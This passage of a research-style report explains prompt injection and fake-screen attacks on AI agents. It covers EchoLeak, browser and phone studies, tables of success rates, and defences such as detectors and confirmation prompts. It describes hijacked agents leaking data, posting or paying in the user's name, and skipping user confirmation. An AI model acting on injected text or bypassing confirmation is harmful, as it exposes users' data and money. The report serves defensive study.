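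Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. Direct injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce content that its provider forbids. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as the model provider's problem. But if a customer talks a shop's chatbot into an unjustified refund, the shop loses the money.

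### Replacing the task, adding to it or ending it

A hijacked agent may drop the user's task. Shapira and colleagues asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a browser on a remote computer, to summarise a page about European cities. Text they had planted on the page made it return a summary about New York instead. Most users would notice that, but they might miss a more plausible change, such as an incorrect price for the flight they asked about.

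An added side task is harder to detect because the user still gets what she asked for. In another demonstration, Operator summarised the page but also posted an embarrassing comment from the user's account. A user who checks only the result has no reason to suspect anything, as with the long tool chains that end in a correct answer.

Planted text can also make an agent abandon its task, for example by making the page appear faulty or the work appear finished. This counts as task hijacking because it doesn't exhaust computing resources or budget, though the harm is a loss of availability. To the user it looks like an ordinary failure, and she may try again. The attacker can still gain from it, as a shop might if price-comparison agents gave up on a rival's pages.

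Tests therefore need to record both whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Checking only the user's task would miss many side tasks, and checking only the attacker's goal would miss cases where the agent ignored the attacker's instruction but was distracted by it and failed the user's task.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak exploited a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email make the assistant leak company data. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and documents. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025).

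The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. PT Security's *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) shows that the score is based on an attack that needed no account and no action by the user, with a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and none on availability. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

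Three failures in handling trust made the attack possible. The program placed an outsider's email in the same context as confidential files. The model then treated the email's text as an instruction. Finally, the program let data leave the company because of that text, without asking the user. PT Security attributes the flaw to a lack of isolation between trust boundaries, which covers the first and third failures. Aim Labs uses its own term, "LLM scope violation", for a model that leaks privileged internal data without the user intending it.

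The third decision is the easiest to correct, because the program can restrict where data may go. An office assistant that never read outside mail would be much less useful, and training can't guarantee that a model will ignore hidden commands. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past several of Microsoft's safeguards. A series of safeguards protects less than their number suggests if an attacker can look for a weakness in each one separately.

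Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The fix ended this route for taking data out of Copilot. Willison lists 14 similar flaws in other products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q, between April 2023 and February 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. If Microsoft did the same, Copilot might still have misread outsiders' text, and an outsider's email could still have distorted its answers.

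### Nine kinds of harm

Shapira and colleagues examined what else a hijacked agent can do if it operates a browser. They built a harmless-looking website about European cities and posted comments on it containing instructions, some as text and some as images. Then they gave four agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising a page. They used test accounts for actions on outside services such as Twitter.

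The agents differed in what they could access. Do Browser runs as an extension in the user's own browser, so it can access the accounts she is logged in to. Browser Use starts a fresh browser on her computer, without those logins but with access to local files. OpenOperator runs on a remote machine and can access neither those logins nor local files. OpenAI's Operator also ran remotely but could keep logins that the user had entered.

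| Harm | Property violated | What the agent must have |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on the camera or microphone | Confidentiality | Camera or microphone permission from an earlier visit |
| Extracting personal information | Confidentiality | Logged-in accounts or stored credentials |
| Stealing passwords or taking over accounts | Confidentiality and integrity | Automatically filled-in passwords or logged-in accounts |
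| Sending out local files | Confidentiality | Access to the user's files |
| Ending the task early | Availability | No special access |
| Repeating an action endlessly | Availability | No special access |
| Acting in the user's name, for example by posting or buying | Integrity | Logged-in accounts or stored credentials |
| Going to a site the attacker chose | Integrity | No special access |
| Giving the user false information | Integrity | No special access |

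The last column matters most to a defender. An agent running in a separate browser with no logins or access to local files is safe from five of these harms, but the other four can affect any agent that can read pages and respond.

The success rates of 80% to 100% come from only one of the four agents, Browser Use, which Shapira and colleagues ran with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran 20 trials for each combination of harm and model. Redirection and disruption succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials, and more sensitive actions, such as sending out a file or posting on social media, in 80% to 100%. For some of the complex actions, they first had to reword the text slightly. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who can test the wording on the same agent beforehand. The demonstrations on the other three agents show that the attacks were possible but don't measure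 how often they worked.

Operator was harder to misuse because it normally asked the user before posting anything. It skipped this step and posted the embarrassing comment only after the user had said she would be away and wanted the task handled from start to finish. Confirmation is a weak safeguard if the agent drops it when a user delegates a task this way, since people often use agents so that they can do something else. All the models in the study are now several generations old.

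### Personal data the agent has already seen

A hijacked agent may hand over only some of the data it can read. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) measured what a simulated banking agent would reveal. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary user tasks with injected instructions. Its 16 banking tasks include handling transactions and summarising statements. The injected instructions were to email the attacker personal data that the agent had come across during the task.

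The researchers tested six models on every task with four versions of the injection, each requesting different data. Most models leaked something in about 20% of cases, and Llama-4 in 40%. Leak rates varied widely between the versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of cases when the injection requested only ordinary personal data. When it requested only a password, every model except Llama-4 refused to send it.

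The models refused less consistently when the text requested a password together with other data. With one other item, GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the password in three of 16 tasks and Llama-4 in two. With two other items, four of the six models revealed it at least once. Safety training had apparently taught the models that passwords are secret but did less to protect addresses and account balances, which a fraudster could also use.

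For most models, the share of user tasks completed fell by 15 to 50 percentage points under attack. Part of this drop comes from the leak itself, because AgentDojo counts a task as completed only if the agent causes no harmful side effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues then wrote 32 more tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. On average, the attacks succeeded about 15% of the time. They succeeded more often when the user's own request involved account information, login details or security settings, and less often when it involved payments. One likely reason for the higher rate is that an injected request for account data resembles what the user asked for. If so, the bookkeeper's assistant might be most at risk when she has just asked it to look up someone's details.

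### Success rates of current models

The newest figures come mostly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, which came out two months earlier.

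Later models have matched or improved on this level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from early September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model that resists injected instructions may still comply with a malicious user.

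OpenAI's results also vary by attack route. GPT-5.6 seldom failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A low attack success rate in chat is therefore poor evidence of how well an agent that reads email resists attacks.

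The table also includes results for earlier Claude models. The Opus 4.6 results and the browser results for Opus 4.8 come from two VentureBeat articles. The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Test | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 10 attempts | 33.6% |
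| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 100 attempts | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Per attempt, no added safeguards | 31.5% |
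| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Per attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The 4.7% figure for Opus 4.5 and the 31.5% figure for Opus 4.8 come from different tests with different attacks, so they do not show that the newer model was worse. In the browser test, the rate without safeguards fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat.

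### Why the rates are not comparable

The number of attempts has the most visible effect. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, an attacker with *k* attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 4.5, *p* was 4.7%, so the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because attacks succeed early in some scenarios, while other scenarios resist many attempts. The rate for 100 attempts therefore can't be reliably calculated from the rate for one.

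Some tests report the share of attempts that succeeded, and others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Suppose an attacker tries ten times in each of 100 scenarios, succeeding once in each of 20 scenarios and never in the other 80. The success rate is 2% per attempt but 20% per scenario.

It is unclear what counts as an attempt in an indirect attack. A stranger who posts one comment cannot adjust it after each failure, but 10,000 agents may read it. At a success rate of 0.1%, the comment would hijack ten agents on average. The actual number could be far from ten, because agents that use the same model are likely to respond to the comment in the same way.

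A rate of zero also has a margin of error. If the true success rate were 2.3%, a test with 129 independent scenarios would still find no successes about one time in 20. Opus 5's result is strong evidence of a low rate in that kind of scenario, but it does not show that injection is impossible. Opus 4.8 had also had a success rate of zero in the 129 browser scenarios when it ran with safeguards and without extended thinking.

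An attacker's knowledge of the target can also matter. In a test with GPT-4o, Alizadeh and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 12.7% to 16.8% when the injected text named both the user and the model correctly. With a wrong name, it fell to 11.1%. If this test used the same 64 combinations of task and injection as their main one, the increase is only two or three cases. It matters more whether attackers reuse known texts or adapt their attack by writing new ones for the target system. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with known attacks on a single channel, its connectors to other services, so the test cannot show how the model would respond to an adaptive attack.

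Researchers also define success differently. Alizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked any of the requested items, so leaking an address counted even if the agent withheld the password. Shapira and colleagues demonstrated redirection by sending Operator to the BBC's news site, a harmless destination. A test that required a completed fraudulent payment would probably produce lower rates. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 is a robustness score, so higher is better, unlike with an attack success rate.

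Rates from the same company may not be comparable over time either. Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5 in June 2026 partly with a new injection benchmark. Replacing old tests is sensible once models do well on them, but a lower rate on a new test may be partly due to the test itself. The safest comparison is between models that faced the same attacks in the same scenarios with the same safeguards, as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did in the Gray Swan test.

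### The lethal trifecta

No model resists every injection, so Willison advises users to look at what an agent can do rather than how well its model resists. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An official tool server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, had all three. It could read private code and public problem reports, which anyone can submit, and it could publish text in proposed changes to a project.

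Users can also assemble the trifecta by accident, since one tool may read their private files while another opens web pages, and neither tool's provider controls the combination. Willison is sceptical of products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. He sees avoiding the combination of all three features as the only safe course for users who combine tools themselves.

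Removing one feature is enough to prevent theft through a hijacked agent, but only if the removal is complete. The ability to send data out is particularly hard to remove. An agent without an email tool may still be able to request a web page, load an image, show the user a link or write to a shared document that the attacker can open, and each of these can carry data to the attacker. The features also don't have to be used at the same time, because a page stays in the context after the agent has read it.

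Other harms do not require all three features. Five of the nine kinds of harm in *Mind the Web* involve no theft of data. Suppose a company has an agent that copies details from suppliers' invoices into its accounts and can't send email or open web pages. A fraudulent invoice contains an instruction to replace another supplier's account number with the fraudster's. The agent makes the change, and the company's ordinary payment software later sends that supplier's payment to the fraudster. No private data leaves the company, and the agent contacts no one outside it.

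| Feature removed | Data theft | Other harm from a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Prevented | Still possible: posting, buying, deleting, misleading the user |
| A way to send data out | Prevented | Still possible: changing or deleting records, abandoning the task, misleading the user |
| Untrusted content | Prevented | Prevented, if all outside text is really gone |

Only removing untrusted content protects against every harm in the table, but few useful agents can do without such content. Even an agent that reads only its company's database may encounter text that customers or suppliers wrote. In a public chatbot, even the user's messages are untrusted.

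The trifecta is therefore a good test for data theft but too narrow for hijacking in general. OpenAI's distinction between sources and sinks covers more, because a sink can be any capability that does harm in the wrong circumstances. An operator can ask what the agent can change, spend, delete or send after it has read a stranger's text. Even if an agent can only read and answer, its answer is still a sink. If it gives the bookkeeper a false account number, she may make the fraudulent payment herself.

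Her email assistant needs all three features of the trifecta because it reads strangers' mail, looks up company records and sends replies. The operator can still narrow them. If the program could retrieve only the records of the supplier in question, a hijacked reply could not include the client list. Limiting replies to the person who wrote would not help much, because that person may be the fraudster. Any change to a supplier's bank details can wait until the bookkeeper has confirmed it by calling a number she already had.

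## How do false screens and forged app commands take over an agent's task?

Some agents operate a screen as a person does, so they can use software they have no other tool for. An attacker can deceive such an agent with a falsified interface command, which is a forged dialog, button, app link or system message that the agent takes for a real one. Unlike text injection, this needs no written instruction. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to pay an invoice on her bank's website. A false notice that her session has expired could lead the assistant, still trying to pay the invoice, to type her password into a page the attacker controls.

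### How an agent sees and uses a screen

After each action, the program takes a new screenshot and gives it to the model. Some agents receive only this image. The model outputs the coordinates of a point on the screen, and the program clicks there or types text. Other agents also receive a list of the buttons, fields and links on the screen, each with a number, a type and a label, and the model chooses a number from the list. On a phone, an agent may also open an app through a link. A link to a map app, for example, can contain the start and destination of a route, so the agent doesn't have to find the icon and fill in the fields.

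A screenshot shows a button's label but not where the button leads, and a structured list can contain items that aren't visible on the display. Both can also be out of date by the time the agent acts, because the screen can change while the model is choosing its next action.

### Three weaknesses

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) traces these attacks to three weaknesses in how developers build the agents. First, the program doesn't record where input came from, so the model receives an advertiser's dialog and an operating system's dialog as the same kind of pixels. Second, nothing checks that a button's function matches its label, so a click may do something other than what the agent sees on the screen. Third, there is poor control over what the user has delegated. The agent works in the user's logged-in session with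 all the user's privileges, including access to payments, and the website cannot distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's.

All three contributed to a demonstration on OpenAI's Operator. The researchers asked it to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The page showed a single harmless-looking button, but clicking it submitted a hidden payment form on another site where the user was logged in. Operator clicked without asking for confirmation. The payment was simulated, and OpenAI has since added protections.

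This technique, called clickjacking, also works on people. Websites can already guard against it by blocking other sites from embedding their pages, which protects agents too. Jones and colleagues partly blame the delay between the agent's screenshot and its click, but a fresh screenshot would not have helped here if the form was hidden from the start.

### Pop-ups in 2024

The best-known measurements come from *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, November 2024), which tested five models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents worked on 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks while conspicuous pop-ups appeared. On average, they clicked a pop-up in 86% of the steps where one was present.

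The average task success rate fell from about 35% to about 18%, a relative decrease of 47%. The drop was much steeper on the desktop tasks (from 25% to 5%) than on the web tasks (from 53% to 46%), many of which took five steps or fewer. The researchers ignored clicks on pop-ups and let the agent continue, so a real attack that opened another site or downloaded a program would probably have done more damage.

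The 86% rate applies when the attacker knows what the user asked for and can refer to it in the pop-up. When the researchers had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the average rate in a smaller test fell from 82% to 32%. Agents clicked blank pop-ups in less than 4% of steps, so the pop-up's text mattered far more than its presence.

Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. A more specific warning, repeated at every step, reduced clicks, but a low click rate per step can still add up over a task. In one test with that warning, an agent clicked in only 10.4% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks. Five independent chances per task at that rate would give a similar figure, 42% (1 − 0.896⁵).

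### What newer agents do

Newer models still click on misleading pop-ups. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 ordinary tasks interrupted by such pop-ups, which the agent could trust or reject. Claude 4.5 Sonnet trusted the pop-up in 94% of tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 44%. Six open models did so in 92% to 100%.

These figures are not comparable with the 86% from 2024, because Ding and colleagues counted a task if the agent clicked in any of three runs. The average rate per run could be between 15% and 44% for Opus and between 31% and 94% for Sonnet. Even so, the gap between two models of the same generation suggests that training can help. The Claude 4.5 models are now about a year old, but their successor Opus 4.6 was still much easier to hijack when it operated a screen than when it wrote code.

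Recent studies also use less conspicuous pop-ups. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) imitated three kinds of everyday notice: checks that the visitor is human, sign-in requests and permission requests. Nothing in the notices is suspicious, and the screenshot does not show the harmful destination of the button. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent went on to enter text in a false login form, grant a permission or start a download.

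The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of elements. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise a page for up to ten rounds, so the rate does not apply to someone who posts one fixed pop-up without knowing the defence. The tests ran on local copies of ten websites.

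Other deceptions exploit the agent's goal of finishing its task. *Prismata* (2026), a proposed defence for web agents, includes tests with pop-ups that offer a one-click shortcut or claim that the task is already complete. An attacker can show such pop-ups without controlling the website by buying advertising space on it. For this reason, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a study of security for screen-operating agents, places its fake pop-ups in advertising banners.

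To make an adversarial image, an attacker computes pixels that cause a model to respond in a chosen way. The image needs no readable message, and a person sees only an ordinary or meaningless picture. *MIRAGE* (2026) studies such images on web pages whose structure is otherwise trustworthy, where the attacker is confined to one legitimate region. According to Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, these methods often require access to the model's internals or to a similar model. They are therefore harder to use against commercial agents than a pop-up, which anyone can write.

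### Forged links and counterfeit buttons on phones

On a phone, the attack may come from another app. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine phone agents against an attacker who controls one harmless-looking app on the same device. Four were commercial products, which the researchers did not name, and five were research systems running on GPT-4o. The researchers ran most attacks ten times on each agent.

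| Deception | Agents affected | Successes in ten trials, where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Forged app link | 4 of 9, all commercial | Recorded only as yes or no |
| App with a forged internal name | 4 of 9, all commercial | Recorded only as yes or no |
| Counterfeit app icon | 3 of 9 | 10 |
| Counterfeit button or field | 6 of 9 | 4 to 9 |
| Altered list of screen elements | 7 of 9 | 2 to 10 |
| Invisible layer over a button | 7 of 9 | 10 |
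| Pop-up between decision and click | 7 of 9 | 10 |

A forged app link works because a malicious app can register as a handler for links meant for another app. When the agent tries to open a route in the map app, the malicious app receives the link instead, and with it the addresses in the route, which may be the user's home and workplace. This attack did not work on the research systems, but three of them opened apps by tapping icons and chose the counterfeit icon every time.

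Altering the list of screen elements interrupted the task because agents that relied on the list could no longer find the button they needed. They either stopped or repeated the same step endlessly. The two agents that used only screenshots were immune, but counterfeit buttons fooled them in seven and nine of ten trials. Changing how an agent sees the screen can reduce one weakness but worsen another. One commercial product could use either method. Switching it from screenshots to the list reduced successful counterfeit-button attacks from five trials to zero, but increased successful list attacks from two to nine.

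According to the paper's summary, every agent failed against invisible layers and pop-ups, but its detailed results show that seven of the nine failed against each. One commercial agent withstood both but opened forged links, and the altered list stopped it in all ten trials.

### Screens that look different to the user

In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested attacks designed to keep a user from noticing a false button even if she watches the agent work. The attacker modifies an app before release, adding misleading content that reaches the agent but is hard for a person to see. Some of it exists only in the text descriptions meant for screen readers. Some is too faint for most people to notice. Some is placed where the phone's camera interrupts the display, so it appears in the screenshot but not on the physical screen.

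The test covered 546 tasks in 13 apps, with five agent systems and three models. The attacker fixed the content in advance, without knowing what the user would request. In running apps, the agents tapped a decoy button in 67.2% of tasks on average. A task counted if the agent tapped the button within five steps in at least two of three runs. The rate was higher, at 77.4%, when the researchers altered only the agent's input and not the app, partly because some changes were hard to reproduce in a real app.

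The overall average mostly reflects agents that read text, because three of the five systems read only text. AppAgent, which read only screenshots, also tapped the decoy in about 67% of tasks on average. The models were small or old (Qwen3.5-Flash, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 E4B). The decoys did nothing harmful, so the rate shows only how often an agent took a first wrong step. A later confirmation might still prevent damage in a real attack.

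Of the 195 people in the user study, 186 examined a screenshot and nine used the app on their own phones. Nobody in either group noticed the faint text without a hint. Even when the researchers told the screenshot group where to look, 37.1% could not see it.

More reasoning made the agent more vulnerable in a test with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a text-only agent. Raising the reasoning setting from minimal to high increased the rate from 43.3% to 79.1% on tasks the apps supported. An agent that reasons longer may return to the false information repeatedly and treat it as evidence. The test covered only one small model, so stronger models may behave differently.

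### False dialogs along the agent's route

An agent can also look safe in a test because it never reaches the planted content. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Probe*, found that when an expert placed the content at a fixed point, agents missed it in 12% to 23% of cases. Their testing system, MobileProbe, first observes an agent's normal route through a task and then chooses where to place the attack, which reduced the misses to between 4% and 6%.

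The MobileProbe tests covered 83 cases in 12 apps. Of these, 44 used malicious text in content such as emails or product reviews, and 39 used false dialogs inside an unofficial copy of an app, such as an ad-free version from outside the official store. MobileProbe could revise each attack for up to 15 rounds.

| Agent | All cases | Malicious text | False dialogs | False dialogs from fixed templates |
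|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 81.8% | 88.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model for locating buttons | 86.3% | 78.0% | 95.7% | 5.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model that can run on a phone | 85.1% | 78.8% | 92.3% | 27.4% |

False dialogs may have done better partly because their success criterion was easier to meet. A dialog succeeded as soon as the agent tapped "Accept", whereas malicious text generally had to produce a result, such as a message sent to the attacker. The difference between the last two columns matters more. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly all dialogs adapted from an existing benchmark, so a test with fixed attacks would have made it look almost immune.

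In many of the successful attacks, the agent still completed the user's task. When attacks aimed to leak or change data, on tasks the agent could normally complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished the user's task 68.1% of the time and the small model 46.4%. Attacks on a more capable agent may therefore be harder to notice, because it more often finishes the user's task as well as the attacker's.

### What filters and watchful users miss

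A text-only filter can help against malicious instructions in a screenshot if the program first extracts the words from the image. It doesn't help against a counterfeit button with the same "Send" label as the real one, or a sign-in notice whose only harmful part is its destination. Checking the agent's written reasoning can also miss an attack. In one example from Zhang, Yu and Yang, the model correctly described the field it meant to click but gave the coordinates named in the pop-up.

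Filters that look for crude forgeries are also unreliable. A second paper titled *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five phone agents in ten apps with the kind of content that other users can post. All five were vulnerable, and a screen's realism did not predict whether the attack would succeed. Each trial scored one action on one screenshot, so the test didn't measure whether the agents would have recovered.

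A user watching the screen might miss each deception for a different reason. She can see a false dialog, but it may convince her too. Ten people who rated examples from MobileProbe gave the false dialogs an average of 4.7 out of 5 for looking authentic, but only 3.4 for how reasonable the requested action was. With an invisible layer, she sees the agent click the correct button. With faint or hidden text, she sees only an unexpected tap, which may look like an ordinary mistake.

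### Checking the origin of dialogs and links

The browser tracks which site supplied each part of a page, and a phone's operating system tracks which app owns each window. The agent's program can use this information directly, because an attacker cannot change it by changing what appears on screen. If a notice looks like a system message but belongs to an advertisement, the program can block the click even if the model selects it.

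Android lets a website's owner specify which app may open the site's links, but this protection doesn't cover link types defined by an app. An agent can also check an app's digital signature before opening it, which would expose a malicious app that copies a genuine one's name or icon.

An origin check shows who made a dialog but not whether its content is true. The false dialogs in MobileProbe belonged to the app that displayed them, so a label with the app's name would have been accurate. A signature check could have revealed that the app was an unofficial copy. Rules about destinations also cause false alarms, since many legitimate websites send visitors to another company to sign in or pay. The program could allow known sign-in and payment services and ask the user about the rest.

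### Comparing the two views

Before a click, the program can query the browser or operating system for the element that would receive it and compare that element with the one the model selected. In the Operator demonstration, the click was supposed to enter a blog but would have gone to a payment form on another site. Checking again immediately before the click also catches a pop-up that appeared while the model was working.

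Wu and colleagues added checks of this kind to one research agent, along with a stricter comparison between the user's request and the text on the screen. In ten trials each, successful attacks with counterfeit buttons fell from nine to two, and those with invisible layers and sudden pop-ups fell from ten to zero. These are large improvements, but the researchers did not redesign the attacks to get around the checks. The results also don't show how often the checks would block legitimate actions. A strict rule would prevent the agent from using programs that draw their own buttons without listing them, or remote desktops that supply only an image.

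Giving an agent a second view of the page helps only if that view contains the fact missing from the screenshot. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that web agents given a list of page elements as well as screenshots were as vulnerable as those given screenshots alone. The list included each button's type and label but not its destination, so both views showed the same harmless-looking request.

Comparing screenshots with the list of elements doesn't show what the user can see on the physical screen. The phone stores the position of its camera cutout, so the program could blank out that area before passing the image to the model. Li, Geng and colleagues suggest reducing the resolution or smoothing the image to remove faint text, but warn that this could also make ordinary tasks harder. Neither measure removes false text descriptions. To catch those, the program would have to compare each description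 with what is visible, but some legitimate buttons have a description and no visible label.

### Confirmation outside the agent's screen

User confirmation is an unreliable safeguard if the model decides when to ask for it, as when Operator posted a comment while the user was away. Jones and colleagues found that a model could also skip confirmation if the situation seemed to justify an exception. They recommend that the surrounding program always require a fresh login for payments and account changes, however confident the model is.

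The agent must also be unable to give the confirmation itself. If the confirmation appears as another dialog on the same screen, the agent may click it, and an attacker can imitate it. A prompt on a second device avoids both problems. So does a fingerprint check by the phone's operating system, provided the agent cannot approve it by tapping.

The confirmation prompt should take its details from the program that will carry out the action, because the agent's summary may repeat information from a false screen. For the bookkeeper's invoice, the bank would show her the recipient, account number and amount before making the payment. She would notice a hidden payment to a stranger even if the agent reported that it had only opened a blog.

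This protection takes time, and people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. It therefore suits payments, password entry, new permissions and software installation better than every click. The user also has to check the account number on the bank's prompt against her own records, because it will match the invoice on her screen if the fraudster has altered that too.

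## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts?

Record caps, budgets and checks on a dialog's origin each address a particular attack. Five other kinds of defence are meant to protect against a wider range of attacks: input detectors, models trained to rank instructions by source, designs that control what untrusted content can influence, limits on the agent's access, and human confirmation. Developers often test these on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can use an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker may learn about the defence from published descriptions or just by seeing which attempts succeed.

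### Fixed and adaptive tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve defences against adaptive attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) summarise the outcome as a rise in attack success rates from nearly zero to over 90%. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that those attackers had large computing resources, full knowledge of the defence and often human help, so the result describes a worst case.

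Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, who could see only how often an injection succeeded and had six rounds to improve it. The table gives their results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Kind | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Added wording | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
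| Spotlighting | Marking of untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Detector | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Rules on actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Plan and rules on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Data tracking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
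| ROPE | Data tracking | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required its text to differ from all the examples it started with. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate. The last column covers only 57 tasks, so a difference of two or three points is one or two tasks.

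GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model that readily follows injected instructions. The adaptive attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 1.8% of cases without any added defence. With nine of the ten defences, it still succeeded more often against GPT-4o-mini than against the undefended Haiku, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of defence.

### Input detectors

A detector examines content before it enters the context, and the program removes, blocks or reports anything that resembles an attack. Some detectors are small trained classifiers, and others are LLMs. In principle they can detect all three classes of attack, but they often miss crawling and fluent sponge inputs. An attacker can also overload a detector that is itself an LLM.

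PIGuard had a perfect result in the fixed test, but the adaptive attack got past it in more than a quarter of cases. PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 66.7% to 43.9%, because it removed harmless content that the agent needed. DataFilter hardly affected legitimate tasks but let through a third of the adaptive attacks.

Detectors did worst when users left the choice of action to a document. With PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and its details, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document requested, though there were only 24 cases of the second kind. If the bookkeeper tells her assistant to do whatever the supplier's email asks, a detector has little basis for distinguishing a malicious request from the expected ones.

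As with detectors of costly inputs, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 honest inputs. The detector flags 95 attacks and 9,999 honest inputs, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, about 0.9%, are real. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take a person 168 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one honest input in 10,500.

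Automatically deleting flagged inputs saves the time spent checking them but harms honest tasks. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest items, an agent that reads 50 of them for a task has about a 40% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If the detector misses 5% of attacks, an attacker with 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Instead of deleting a flagged email, the program could keep it in the context and require approval before the assistant sends anything for the rest of that task. A false alarm would then delay a reply without removing the information needed to write it.

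### Models that rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model on conflicts between instructions and reward it for following the source with more authority. Text in emails, web pages and tool results carries no authority of its own. This training mainly addresses indirect injection, but it can also make a model less likely to reveal its hidden instructions. It does little against an attacker who extracts data by asking ordinary questions, or against a web page that makes the model reason for longer without contradicting any instructions.

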